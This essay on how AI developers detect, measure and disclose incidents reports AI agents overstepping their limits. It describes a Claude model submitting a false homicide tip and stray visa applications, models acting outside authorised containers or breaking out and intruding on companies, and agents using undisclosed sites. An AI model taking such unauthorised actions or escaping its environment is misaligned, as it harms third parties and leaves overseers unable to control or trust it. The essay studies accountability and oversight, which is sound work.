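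Anthropic took much longer to find the false homicide tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted it on 18 July and the company found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic informed the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny.

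The tip came before the August repairs, so it doesn't show that they failed. But the new classifier, as Anthropic describes it, might not have caught the tip. The model had filled in a form on a website it was supposed to visit, without escaping from anything or gaining unexpected internet access.

Slow discovery can also let a failure recur. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the first stray visa application within a few weeks of its occurring in May, the company could have blocked the site before the other 19 in August.

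Victims can't be relied on to report incidents either. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### Measuring whether an organisation learns

Organisations' ratings of their own incident response are a poor measure of how well they responded. Stanford HAI reports that, in the AI Index survey, the share of organisations with incidents that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% in a year. They may have become worse at responding, or just more aware of what a good response requires. Measures based on dates and counts are harder to dispute.

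| Measure | In the invented clinic | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 40 minutes, from 18:00 to the patient's call | It leaves out incidents that nobody has found |
| Notification delay | The time from that call until the last patient knows the truth | A quick message may contain false information |
| Share found by the organisation itself | None of one, since a patient found it | Outsiders may not know how to report a problem |
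| Recurrence | False cancellations per empty calendar after the repair | A narrow definition of "the same failure" hides repeats |
| Test coverage | One incident, one regression test | A weak test counts as much as a good one |

Average detection delay is easy to misread because a better search can raise it. When Anthropic found the January incident in August, its records gained a case with a delay of at least 182 days. A company that hadn't looked would have missed the case and had a lower average. An organisation can test its searches by planting harmless cases in its logs and measuring how many its reviewers find and how quickly.

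The number of repeat failures is meaningful only relative to the number of times the failure could have happened. If a failure used to happen once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs without one to be fairly confident that the repair helped. The clinic can learn faster by counting only the evenings when the calendar returns an empty list. At 12 such faults a year, three months would provide about three tests of the repair, which are more informative than 90 evenings without a fault. Fault injection can provide many more tests.

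### Does liability keep people quiet?

A company that describes its mistakes in detail gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cite the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

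The EU's 2014 aviation regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which employees aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. A duty to report incidents is therefore compatible with lenient treatment of the people who report them.

Aviation is only a partial model for AI, because its leniency mostly protects individuals, while AI laws require companies to report. Protecting a receptionist who admits to approving a bad message does patients very little harm, but shielding the software firm from claims could leave a patient who missed chemotherapy without compensation. Liability also gives the firm a reason to prevent the next incident.

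Near misses are a better place to start, because nobody has been harmed and there is usually no legal claim at stake. A law could keep confidential near-miss reports out of court while leaving the original logs available to anyone who is harmed later. Companies would still worry about their reputations, but sending the reports to a neutral body that removes names could help.

### Selective disclosure

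Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose what the public learns. On 2 September 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that its answers about the security incidents were insufficient. He complained that the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions. In particular, it hadn't said how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised container.

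OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. The Next Web reports that the company asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, and that researchers then said its own agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

In Anthropic's defence, it published the full transcript of the most serious incident a week after Casar's letter, gave METR wide access, and announced a regular process for reporting model behaviour, with criteria for what it will publish and when. In July it had urged other laboratories to review their own tests. Some omissions have good reasons. In October Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations because they asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

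These replies show that voluntary disclosure can be valuable, but not that it is representative. Much of the public evidence about agents' failures comes from Anthropic, partly because it has searched its records and published what it found. This doesn't show that its agents fail more often than those of a company that has published nothing. It would also be unfortunate if a company lost customers for disclosing failures, because others would learn not to disclose theirs.

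Common rules would reduce this penalty by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of event. Casar's unanswered question would be worth including. If each developer published how often its agents had left their authorised environments, how many runs it had searched and how it had searched them, outsiders could begin to compare rates.
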